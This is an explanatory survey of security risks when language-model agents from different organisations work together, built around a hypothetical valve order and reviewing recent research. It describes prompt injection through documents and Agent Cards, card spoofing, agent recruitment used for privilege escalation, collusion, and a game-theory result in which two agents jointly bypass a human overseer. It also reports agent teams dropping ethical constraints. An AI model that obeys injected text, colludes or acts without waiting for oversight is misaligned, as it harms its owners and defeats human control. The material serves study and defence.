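# Security threats when language models from different organisations work together: changing groups, collusion and risks that cross organisational boundaries

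## What changes when language models run by different organisations work together?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to carry out tasks such as searching a database, sending an email or placing an order. When agents from different organisations exchange messages and pass each other work, they form a cross-domain multi-agent system, which has several owners and nobody in authority over all of it. Researchers began studying the security of these systems as a separate topic only around 2023, and they have not yet settled on its terminology.

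*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, describes an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and the results back into text. The loop matters for security because whatever comes back, from a web page or from another firm's agent, becomes input to the next plan.

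An agent's owner is the person or organisation that runs it and whose interests it should serve. A domain is everything under one owner's policies, logs and access rules. Under the test in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026), a domain includes only what the authority in charge can change without anyone else's approval. By this test, a call to a vendor's software does not by itself cross a boundary, but two separately governed units of one company can have a boundary between them.

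An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. Delegation means handing over a part of the task, together with some of the authority to carry it out. The attack that comes up most often is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where a user types the hostile instruction, from indirect injection, where the instruction is in a document or web page that the agent reads. A message from another company's agent is also outside content, so it can carry an injection just as a web page can.

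(One word to watch in this literature is "principal". Some researchers use it for the party on whose behalf an agent acts, others for the participating agent itself. "Owner" and "agent" avoid the muddle.)

### One order, three firms

In a hypothetical order, a manufacturer needs 400 valves by Friday. An employee tells the manufacturer's procurement agent to keep the total, including delivery, under £20,000 and never to reveal that limit to a seller. The supplier runs an inventory agent, and a haulage company runs a scheduling agent.

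1. The procurement agent asks the inventory agent for a quotation.
2. The inventory agent checks the warehouse and offers 400 valves at £48 each, £19,200 in all, ready on Wednesday.
3. The procurement agent accepts. It delegates the transport to the inventory agent, with authority to spend up to £800 on the buyer's account with the carrier.
4. The inventory agent rewrites the transport request in its own words and sends it to the scheduling agent.
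5. The scheduling agent books a lorry for Thursday at £740 and confirms to both.

| Agent | What it can see | What it may do | What its owner's log holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement (buyer) | Stock forecasts, the ceiling, rival quotations | Accept offers within the ceiling; delegate part of the budget | The employee's instruction; messages to and from the supplier; the carrier's confirmation |
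| Inventory (supplier) | Warehouse stock, lowest acceptable price, other customers' orders | Quote, reserve stock, spend up to £800 of the buyer's money on transport | The buyer's request and the reworded version |
| Scheduling (carrier) | Routes, lorry capacity, other customers' bookings | Commit a lorry and charge the buyer's account | The reworded request and the booking |

The procurement agent is a weak orchestrator here because it can only send requests to other companies' agents, not give them orders as an orchestrator within a single company can.

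Nobody has attacked anything yet, and the arrangement already leaks a little: the supplier can add £19,200 to £800 and guess the ceiling.

Suppose the carrier books an express lorry for £1,500 because it received a request to book transport regardless of cost. The buyer's log contains the £800 limit, but the carrier's log contains a properly authenticated request without one. Only the supplier's log contains both versions, so finding out where the limit was lost depends on records held by the party under suspicion.

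Li and Xia examine the same difficulty from the side of the organisation that receives the request. In their example, a company's agent renews a cloud service. The cloud provider sees an authenticated request and its effect on the provider's own resources, but not the employee's original instruction, the limits on the agent, or whether a tool or retrieved text changed the task along the way. The company can hand over its log, but it controls that log and is using it to prove its own account. If the company withdraws the agent's authority after the request has gone through, the provider still has to choose whether to honour, quarantine, reverse or dispute the action. Digital signatures only partly help, because a valid signature ties a record to its issuer without establishing that the recorded event happened or that the record is complete.

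The firms in the valve order would be reluctant to pool their logs, because the buyer's log contains rival quotations, the supplier's contains its lowest price and the carrier's contains other customers' shipments. *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) points out that contracts, regulation or privacy law may also forbid sharing them.

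### What a single owner can take for granted

If the manufacturer also owned the warehouse and the lorries, and ran all three agents, the missing limit would be a routine fault. An administrator would write the £800 rule once and the software would apply it at every step. If the rule were still broken, the administrator would read one log, find the rewording, stop the inventory agent, withdraw its credentials and cancel the lorry. With three owners, each firm still needs its own policy, log and administrator, but none of these covers the whole order.

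The first change is that no single policy covers all the models. Each firm applies its own rules, and those rules may use different terms. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists as an open research problem how organisations can agree on what a task's scope means across their different interfaces and classes of data, especially when someone states the task in plain language. For example, "arrange collection" might include insurance at one firm and exclude it at another.

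Identity is also harder to verify when agents work across organisations. Companies already let each other's staff log in through federation, in which one organisation vouches for a user and another accepts its word. The usual standards assume a stable human identity, a single login event and an existing trust relationship. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, agents break these assumptions because they create sub-agents on demand, pick up new capabilities mid-session and produce actions whose chain of delegation can cross four or five boundaries. No organisation can assemble or verify that chain alone. The OpenID Foundation, which writes login standards, makes a compatible point in *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges*. It says present methods work because today's agents are fairly simple, stay inside one domain, behave predictably and get frequent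 human oversight.

The supplier may also replace the model behind its inventory agent without anyone's permission. The buyer will then be dealing with a different agent from the one it tested.

How much of this control an owner loses depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish singular governance, where one organisation runs every agent; federated governance, where several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules; and open environments, where agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. If the three firms trade through a marketplace with a rulebook, their system is federated, and the rules could require a minimum log from each firm. If their agents found one another on the internet through Agent Cards, which are published self-descriptions, there may be no rulebook.

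Companies have exchanged electronic orders for decades without a new field of security research, but those older orders have fixed fields. A quantity field holds a number, which can't make the receiving software email its price list to a stranger. Agents often communicate in free-form language and act on what they read. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues regard that freedom as essential to agents' ability to generalise across tasks, but also as what makes new attacks possible. Forcing every message into fixed fields would therefore remove some of the danger, but also much of the reason for using agents.

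### Who the attacker is

Security researchers start from a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what the attacker can do, and what the defence should guarantee regardless. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a systematisation of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes four positions from which an attack can begin. An attack on the valve order could begin from any of them.

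- An external adversary controls content or services outside the system. Somebody plants an instruction in a product data sheet that the inventory agent will read.
- A user-level adversary acts through an authorised user interface. A customer with a legitimate account at the carrier types requests designed to extract other customers' bookings.
- A member adversary controls one or more of the participating agents. The inventory agent itself works against the buyer, because its owner is dishonest or because an intruder has taken it over.
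- An infrastructure adversary controls something the agents share, such as the coordinator, the message router, the common memory or the monitoring system. Here it might be whoever operates the marketplace.

Two attackers in the same position may differ in whether they can alter messages, change who receives them, admit new members or use delegated authority. Yang and colleagues want a threat model to specify these abilities along with the property being protected. They add that, for groups whose membership changes, a guarantee such as "safe if fewer than a third of the members are malicious" is meaningless until someone has defined who counts as a member.

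Ko and colleagues assume a narrower adversary by default, a single malicious or corrupted agent that can see only the messages the policy between the organisations already lets it see. This is a member adversary with one agent. It's a sensible baseline, since an attack that needs so little should worry everyone. They also claim that even one such agent can exploit any of the seven challenges they list, though they grant that coalitions make some attacks, such as stealthy collusion, more feasible. Several of their scenarios don't fit that claim well. Their collusion example needs two cooperating agents. In another, an outside contractor questions two company models, which makes the contractor a user. In a third, a patient alters a prescription after the agents have finished their work, so no agent needs to be hostile.

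Harm may also occur without an attacker. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues propose recording whether the intent behind a harmful action came from a human's explicit aim, from behaviour that emerged from the agent's own training, or from a mixture, in which a person sets a broad goal and the agent works out the harmful details. The damage can look identical in each case, but the fix differs, because restricting user access won't fix a badly trained model.

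### Seven challenges and the evidence behind them

The list by Ko and colleagues fits the cross-organisational case most closely. They group items 1 to 4 under agent behaviour and items 5 to 7 under the data that agents exchange, and they propose metrics for each.

1. Unvetted dynamic grouping: teams form and dissolve while a task is running, so a team can take in a member that nobody has checked.
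2. Collusion control: agents with different owners coordinate to do harm, and no auditor sees both sides.
3. Conflicting incentives and goals: each agent serves its owner, and without a common authority to confirm identities, one of them can impersonate somebody and steer the group.
4. Distributed self-tuning misalignment: agents that learn from each other's updates drift towards an objective that no owner chose.
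5. Cross-domain provenance obscurity: separate logs break the trail from a bad decision back to the input that caused it.
6. Cross-domain context bypass: an outsider splits a forbidden question into permitted ones and puts them to different agents.
7. Cross-domain confidentiality and integrity: encryption that hides data from the agents also leaves nobody able to vouch for the result.

Ko and colleagues call their paper a Perspective. It reports no experiments, and its attack examples are invented. Some elements of the examples are real (attackers have planted backdoored models on Hugging Face, the public model repository), but nobody has observed the full chains of events that the paper describes. According to the paper's own table, prior work provides no evidence for five of the seven challenges it lists, and partial evidence for the other two, which are collusion, and confidentiality and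 integrity. Earlier experiments on collusion showed secret coordination between models but did not cover a setting without any global observer. Earlier work on confidentiality did not cover data that passes through several organisations in turn.

The paper presents a "no" in that table as a sign that researchers have neglected the problem. It could equally mean that nobody had shown the problem to be real. The list is therefore best used as a set of hypotheses. Some look very plausible, such as the broken log trail, which follows almost directly from how companies keep records. Others are much more speculative, such as the joint drift of agents that share training updates.

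Later research has only partly filled the gap. Of the 197 works that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 44 mainly evaluate security. Group membership stays fixed in 42 of those, and the other two let agents create new agents to a limited extent, under a single administrator. As of September 2026, then, these benchmarks had hardly tested what happens when unfamiliar agents join from other organisations, which is the form of the first item on the list that matters here.

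### Where the field came from

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trace the name "multi-agent security" to a 2023 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published an early overview, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues. It sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

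Miscoordination occurs when agents fail to coordinate despite having the same goal. The report includes a small experiment with driving agents built on GPT-3.5, now an old model. The researchers trained one copy on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Both copies had the goal of letting the ambulance through, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the base models without this training.

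Conflict occurs between agents whose goals differ but overlap. It means any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. If the procurement and inventory agents haggle until Thursday's lorry has left, that is conflict, even though neither was hostile. Collusion is cooperation where the designers of a system wanted competition, such as when the agents of two rival suppliers keep their quotations high.

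Hammond and colleagues treat security as one of seven risk factors that can lead to such failures, along with others such as private information and feedback loops. They examine how groups of agents go wrong in general, regardless of who owns them. Ko and colleagues focus more narrowly on concrete security failures in workflows that cross organisations, and they describe their list as a complement to the broader survey.

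Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, who first released their paper in May 2025, the same month as Ko and colleagues, take a still wider view. They count the people and institutions around the agents as part of what needs protecting, so they would include a phishing email to the carrier's dispatcher. They acknowledge that few people have yet seen the threats they describe in practice, though the structure of these systems makes them possible. Their central claim is that a group of agents can be unsafe even when every agent in it is safe on its own.

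## Why can agents that are each safe form an unsafe group?

A property composes if a group must have it whenever every member does. For example, if every agent writes only in English, so does the group. But three agents that each spend no more than £800 can spend £2,400 between them, so keeping to a spending limit doesn't compose. Safety in multi-agent systems may not compose either, in which case agents that are each safe could form an unsafe group.

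A developer tests an agent by giving it inputs and checking what it does with them. These tests don't cover what happens in a group, where other agents write many of the agent's inputs and whether its output causes harm depends on what they do next. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how a group can lack a property that its members have, such as a willingness to accept shutdown, or have one that no member has, such as a dangerous capability.

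This claim is only that no one can infer a group's safety from its members' test results. It would still be true if groups were safe most of the time. Experiments are needed to find out how often that inference fails, and how badly.

### What interaction adds to a failure

Suppose the supplier's inventory agent obeys an instruction hidden in a product data sheet and emails its price list to an attacker. The other two agents in the valve order made no difference. Yang and colleagues call this an inherited effect, meaning that the failure stays largely the same when the agents no longer interact. This failure shows that the inventory agent is vulnerable, but it isn't evidence of a multi-agent problem.

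Suppose the inventory agent also copies the hidden instruction into its quotations, and the buyer's procurement agent obeys it too. The attack was already possible against one agent, but interaction has spread it to a second firm. Yang and colleagues call this an interaction-amplified effect. Interaction can also make a failure more likely, more persistent or more damaging, or increase the privileges it gains.

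A composition-induced effect appears only when agents or steps are combined. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Arif, Lou and Zheng, who split a hostile prompt into fragments that look less suspicious on their own, then compared the effect of single fragments with that of the combination. The £800 limit that was lost in rewording is a more ordinary example, since every agent handled a valid request.

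The fourth role covers failures that a single agent could not have, which Yang and colleagues call structurally multi-agent. Suppose a marketplace admits a new supplier only if two of three independent agents approve, and one intruder secretly controls two of them. The safeguard fails because those two agents are no longer independent, and independence is a relation between agents. Collusion is also a failure of this kind.

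A researcher can distinguish the first three by rerunning the task without the interaction and checking whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears. The result affects what to repair. For example, better defences inside the inventory agent would prevent the price list leak but would not fix the marketplace vote.

### Reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose the manufacturer has three agents check every contract, and each misses 10% of the faulty ones. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of faulty contracts.

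Suppose instead that half of each reviewer's misses come from a kind of fault that none of the three can recognise. These faults make up 5% of the total. Each reviewer also misses about 5.3% of the remaining faults, independently of the others, which adds roughly 0.01 percentage points to the share that all three miss. About 5% of faults therefore get past all three reviewers, some fifty times as many as the manufacturer expected. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would not bring the figure below 5%.

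Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each misses 10% in both cases.

Safe agents can form an unsafe group without conspiring. Yang and colleagues note that agents can lose their independence through a shared model, prompt, search tool or poisoned source, and that their agreement then makes the evidence look stronger than it is. This overlap is harder to spot across organisations. For example, a buyer may treat checks by its supplier's agent and its carrier's agent as two more independent opinions when all three firms rent the same model.

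How alike are copies of one model in practice? Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran a series of experiments on this and published them in August 2026. In the usual setup, researchers started a group of agents on the same Claude model, gave each its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and an identical prompt, and provided a forum where the agents could talk. Some experiments added a shared store of code or removed the forum. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how often the agents made the same choice:

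- In an early run of a task to build a computer game, 30 agents came online together, and 18 of them created a separate line of work on the code under exactly the same name, "mvp-game-loop".
- In a fiction workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- When researchers asked a group to each create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. They could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

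A duplicate title is harmless, but the same habit did more damage when agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000. Asking often is reasonable when only one agent does it, so a test of one agent might have found nothing wrong. The setup was harsh, though, and Anthropic suggests that a forum for agreeing on rules might prevent such a flood, depending on the agents' prompts and how inclined the model is to cooperate. Similar agents can also end up keeping prices high together.

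In another experiment, groups often failed to use knowledge that their members had. Researchers divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, while facts held by individual agents favoured the right one. The agents discussed the decision and then voted. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups on the other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A unanimous vote in such a group may mean only that the agents discussed what they all already knew.

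These results come from copies of Claude, mostly with the same prompt. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claudes. We therefore can't tell from these results how far models from different developers share blind spots. They might share few because their training differs, or many because developers train on much of the same text. Tests on copies also can't reveal problems caused by differences between agents, such as the clash between two driving agents when one followed American rules for ambulances and the other followed Indian rules. And since the 30 game-building agents had the same model and the same prompt, we can't tell how much each contributed to the 18 identical names.

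Anderson thinks that AI companies underestimate correlated failure. Many agents may read the same website or work in the same codebase, so one feature of that environment could make them all misbehave at once, even if none had a hidden plan beforehand. He recommends monitoring the agents with a different model from the one they run on, ideally one from a different model family. Judging by the reviewer arithmetic, this is good advice to the extent that models from different families miss different problems.

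### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

Correlated errors require several agents to go wrong in the same way. A group can also do harm because each agent handles only a small part of the task and none of them checks whether the whole task follows the rules that apply to it.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to "AI organisations", meaning teams of agents with different roles and a common goal. Both ran on the same model. In every task, the profitable answer conflicts with the decent one. In ten tasks, the agents write a consultant's proposal for a situation based on a case in which a US federal agency acted against a company, for example over discriminatory lending. In the other two, they write software. One program recommends news to maximise views,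 using data in which fake stories get more views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging them.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations' consultancy proposals scored 0.55 higher on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ethics score measures how closely a proposal follows the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The gaps were smaller in the software tasks, where the organisations scored about 0.15 lower on ethics. For these tasks, the ethics score measures how many fake articles the recommender promotes or how many sepsis cases the policy misses.

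Single agents refused the consultancy tasks more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, so refusals might have produced the whole gap. When Shen and colleagues removed them, the gap fell from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the original seven-point scale, so refusals explain about a fifth of it. The scores also came from a language model, which might have given cautious wording higher scores. To check this, the researchers asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out, without telling them where the proposals came from. The crowdworkers gave the organisations 0.38 on average and the single agents 0.72, which is still a large gap, though narrower than the one the model found for the same proposals. These ratings reflect ordinary moral judgement rather than expert opinion.

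The transcripts suggest how the organisations went wrong. A manager agent divided the task, and constraints that it did not write into a subtask tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their work, ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the senders. When an agent refused to take part, the others carried on without it, and the final proposal contained no refusal.

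Review by other agents didn't help much. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent for approval. The second agent had developed a more balanced method itself but approved the proposal without comment. This explanation is based on reading transcripts, so it is plausible but hasn't been shown to be the cause.

An attacker can exploit the same narrowing deliberately. According to Anderson, the GTG-1002 hacking group did this when it divided a cyber-espionage campaign among Claude agents.

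The size of the gap varies by model and task. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. The ethics penalty for working as an organisation shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 in consultancy and from 0.15 to under 0.01 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task because the single agents and the organisations had improved by the same amount. The researchers found no general gap for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even as a single agent, so its scores had little room to fall, and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format.

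The effect depends on the model and the task, and training a better individual agent sometimes removes it, so groups do not always behave worse. This variation matters for safety testing because a developer who had tested only single agents could not have predicted that the gap would disappear with Opus 4.5 in the sepsis task but remain in the news task.

Changing the structure had less effect. Across 90 consultancy organisations, which differed in size, hierarchy, roles and who could email whom, the gap did not depend strongly on structure. All of these teams had a single designer and a shared goal, which agents with different owners lack.

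### Agents that would each wait for permission

Sometimes the members of a group see the whole problem and still do something together that none would do alone. The clearest example concerns corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it, correct it or switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game, a simple model of corrigibility, in 2017. An agent that is unsure whether its action would do good or harm can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Waiting helps because a human who knows the answer will tend to permit good actions and block harmful ones. But humans make mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough will act without asking.

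Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out where the line falls. Let $\mu$ be the agent's average estimate of the benefit, $\sigma$ its uncertainty (the standard deviation of a bell curve) and $\beta$ the human's tendency to err. The agent waits if

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, it waits whenever its estimate lies between −0.5 and 0.5. More uncertainty makes it more willing to wait, and a more error-prone human makes it less willing.

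The paper then adds a second agent. Each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a single marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other campaign to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they split one budget, with 40% going to the first and 60% to the second. The table gives each agent's expected result, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
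|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible by itself. If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. The same holds with the roles reversed.

Together they don't wait. Suppose both start by waiting, with expected results of 0.39 and 0.40.

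1. Agent 1 can raise its figure to 0.41 by launching, because the manager then loses the option of running only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money.
2. With campaign 1 running, agent 2 expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches.
3. Agent 1 now expects −0.10 from having launched, but going back to waiting would be worse, at −0.18.

Both agents have now bypassed the manager, and neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in the table that doesn't involve choosing at random. By their own estimates, both agents are worse off than if both had waited.

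Corrigibility does compose in one special case, when the profits of the two campaigns simply add up. Agent 2's action then changes the total by the same amount whatever agent 1 chooses, so agent 1 waits just as it would alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents, but a small bonus for running both campaigns can break the result. If the bonus is 0.15, an agent with an estimate of 0.4 would wait if it were alone. When the other agent acts, its launch becomes worth 0.55, which is above the threshold, so it launches without asking. In general, an agent's decision depends on how much its action adds given what the others are doing, and a test of that agent alone can't measure this.

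The margins in the advertising example are small, and the agents hold opposite beliefs that they never discuss. The paper contains no experiment with language models, which may not weigh expected benefits this way. It also assumes one overseer and agents that choose at the same time, and it leaves agents with several owners to future work. Agrawal and colleagues expect such cases to be harder, though communication might help agents agree to wait. The failure also requires a fallible manager, because neither agent could gain by bypassing the decision if the manager never erred. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had already studied simpler two-agent versions, including one based on attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

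An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues includes a looser illustration with two owners. Two countries' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both wait for their governments, each gets a payoff of 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. A system that waits while the other acts gets only 2. Each system does best by matching the other, so the outcome depends on what each predicts the other will do. Two buyers' agents competing for the last 400 valves could face the same choice. Each might normally ask an employee before committing, but could lose the valves by asking.

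### When the group is no worse

Interaction can also reduce risk. Yang and colleagues say that the same architecture may be safer or more dangerous depending on the models, the roles and the property that needs protecting. For example, even with their shared blind spot, the three contract reviewers jointly miss 5% of faults, half as many as one reviewer would. The danger is that people will believe the figure is 0.1% and relax other checks as a result.

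Evidence that groups acquire new capabilities is also weaker than it first looks. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. The group found 266 vulnerabilities. Independent agents on the same model, each searching its own section of code, found 21.

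However, the coordinating agents used 27 million tokens, the small chunks of text developers use to measure a model's work, while the independent agents used 6.5 million. The researchers also confined the independent agents to the core code, and about half of the 266 vulnerabilities lay outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, and the independent agents found nine that the group missed. A test that let the independent agents choose where to search too would better separate the effect of coordination from the effect of that freedom.

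Anderson accepts the result but doubts that it applies to real attacks. He argues that an agent can find a flaw in one piece of code alone, but an intruder may need to chain several flaws. Many agents working in parallel can also do more before the defenders respond. He points to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents used exploits that other agents had shared. His argument is reasonable, but Anthropic's experiment scored individual flaws and did not test whether a group is better at combining them.

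## How do agents join a group, and where does vetting fail?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the agents before the task began, but agents that do business may have to find partners while the task is running. This change of members during a task is called dynamic grouping. Suppose the carrier's lorry breaks down on Thursday morning, with the 400 valves still in the warehouse. The supplier's inventory agent looks for another haulage company and finds an agent that neither the supplier nor the buyer has dealt with. It drops the first carrier and gives the new agent the £800 transport budget.

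A human dispatcher would vet a new haulier, perhaps by ringing the company and asking for proof of insurance. Vetting an agent means checking its identity, software and behaviour before letting it into the group. Ko and colleagues point out that security planning usually starts from a stable set of components, but in these groups nobody knows the components in advance.

### Finding an agent

The inventory agent might find the new haulier through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for communication between agents from different makers. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it, says more than 150 organisations support it. AI Era's *A2A Protocol* dates version 1.0 to March 2026. One aim of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is to let agents work together without seeing each other's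 internal workings. This protects trade secrets, but it also stops the inventory agent from inspecting the agent it is about to hire.

It reads an Agent Card instead, a file in which an agent's owner describes the agent. As Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, set out, version 1.0 defines 14 fields and requires eight of them. The new haulier's card might look like this:

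| Field | What the haulier might put there | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | "Same-day lorry booking, northern England" | Yes |
| Skills | "Reserve a lorry", with sample requests | Yes |
| Supported interfaces | The web address that takes requests | Yes |
| Version, capabilities, input and output formats | Technical settings | Yes |
| Provider | The haulage company's name | No |
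| Security schemes and requirements | How a customer's agent must log in | No |
| Signatures | One or more digital signatures | No |
| Documentation and icon addresses | Links | No |

Most of what a careful customer would want is optional. A card can be valid without naming the company behind the agent.

A2A leaves open how an agent gets hold of a card. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery*, a guide from 2025, describes ways of doing it that depend on trust in different people:

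- The agent fetches the card from a fixed address on the haulier's website. The secure web connection confirms which domain sent the card, but the agent has to trust that the domain belongs to a real haulier.
- The agent searches a registry, which is a catalogue of agents that a company or marketplace maintains. It then relies on whatever checks the registry's operator made. When the guide appeared, A2A had no standard interface for registries.
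- A developer writes the card into the agent's settings. A person has then chosen the partner, but the agent can't replace a broken lorry this way.

*AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, distinguishes between discovery before a task and discovery during it. Discovery during a task, such as when an agent looks for a haulier, is riskier because there may be no employee watching.

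Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid public cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. This suggests that hiring a stranger's agent from the open web was still rare in 2026. The search could not find agents in private registries, so it is weak evidence about use inside companies.

Two reviewers independently judged the text of all 310 cards. After discussing their ten disagreements, they labelled 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein and included the claim that for certain questions "Einstein should be the top recommendation". A person would recognise this as advertising, but a language model choosing an agent might treat it as an instruction, because the card's text enters the model's input alongside its task. The attack can therefore work before anyone has hired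 the attacker's agent.

The survey shows that cards are open to misuse and that somebody has tried it. One example is closer to search-engine spam than to a break-in, so the survey isn't evidence that criminals are using cards.

Discovery can also go wrong inside one company. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni reported that AI agents in ServiceNow, a widely used system for managing a company's internal services, could find and recruit one another by default. AppOmni showed that a user with few privileges could write an instruction into a record and wait for a colleague with more access to have an agent process it. That agent could then recruit a more powerful one to copy or change data that the first user couldn't reach. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation.

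This was a failure in how the agents were grouped, because although the attack began with prompt injection, the damage depended on a default setting that made the second agent reachable. Researchers demonstrated the attack within a single owner's system, where an administrator could change the default. Three firms that find each other's agents on the web have no shared administrator who could do this.

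### What a signature on a card proves

The inventory agent now has a card and needs to know whose it is. A digital signature can help with this. Under the signing rules that the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the process works as follows:

1. The haulier's software rewrites the card in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no spare spaces, so that identical cards always produce identical text.
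2. The software signs this text with a private key and adds the signature to the card.
3. The inventory agent's software puts the card it received into the same standard form. It then fetches the matching public key and checks the signature against the text.

The check fails if anyone has changed even one letter since the text was signed. A successful check shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this text.

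A valid signature doesn't establish who the signer is, because it can include the web address of the public key, and an attacker can put their own address there. A client that accepts keys from any address learns only that the signer owns a key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore stresses that the client needs a policy on which issuers to accept, how to obtain their keys and what to do when an issuer revokes one. The inventory agent has no such policy for a haulier it discovered ten minutes ago.

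Even a perfect identity check doesn't test whether the card's claims are true. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider two attackers. The first breaks into a real haulier's website and replaces its card, but can't sign the false card without also stealing the key. The second registers a new domain and publishes a dishonest card, which they can validly sign because the card is their own.

Owners may sign their cards, and clients should verify signatures when they are present. If a client also accepts unsigned cards, the attacker who replaced the haulier's card can avoid this check more simply by leaving the signature out. In the examples in AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide to one framework for building agents, the client's developer supplies the verifier. If the developer omits it, the client does not check signatures.

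Finally, the signature covers only the card, not the agent it describes. If the haulier replaced its model overnight, the card would still pass the check.

### Choosing between lookalikes

The main experiment on how well agents detect false cards and dishonest agents without outside help is in *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a test system from the A2A project's official sample code, in which a host agent passes users' requests to three remote agents. They adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance, then ran six attacks. The benchmark has 1,800 tasks, with 300 for each of five attacks and 300 harmless ones that the sixth attack reuses.

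Card spoofing is one of two attacks on admission. A model has to pick a card for a task from a set containing one genuine card and several near-copies, and the attack succeeds if it picks a copy. Some copies contain a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one, or add ".evil.com" to the web address. Others raise the version number from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 or switch one setting from true to false.

The copies won about 82% of the time, averaged over five models from 2024 and 2025. This sounds alarming, but there were about ten copies for each genuine card, so a model choosing at random would have picked a copy about 90% of the time. A smaller experiment varied the number of copies:

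| Copies beside the genuine card | How often a copy won | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |

Li and colleagues conclude that discovery collapses almost completely as the number of copies grows. The figures fit a simpler explanation, which is that the models could barely tell the cards apart and chose almost at random, so each extra copy lowered the chance of picking the real one. Ordinary software can catch a Cyrillic letter, but no reader could tell from the text of two cards whether version 1.0.0 or version 1.0.1 is the impostor. The card template also had no signature field. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that an agent can't establish authenticity by reading a card, but little evidence about how often spoofing would defeat a system that checks signatures against known issuers.

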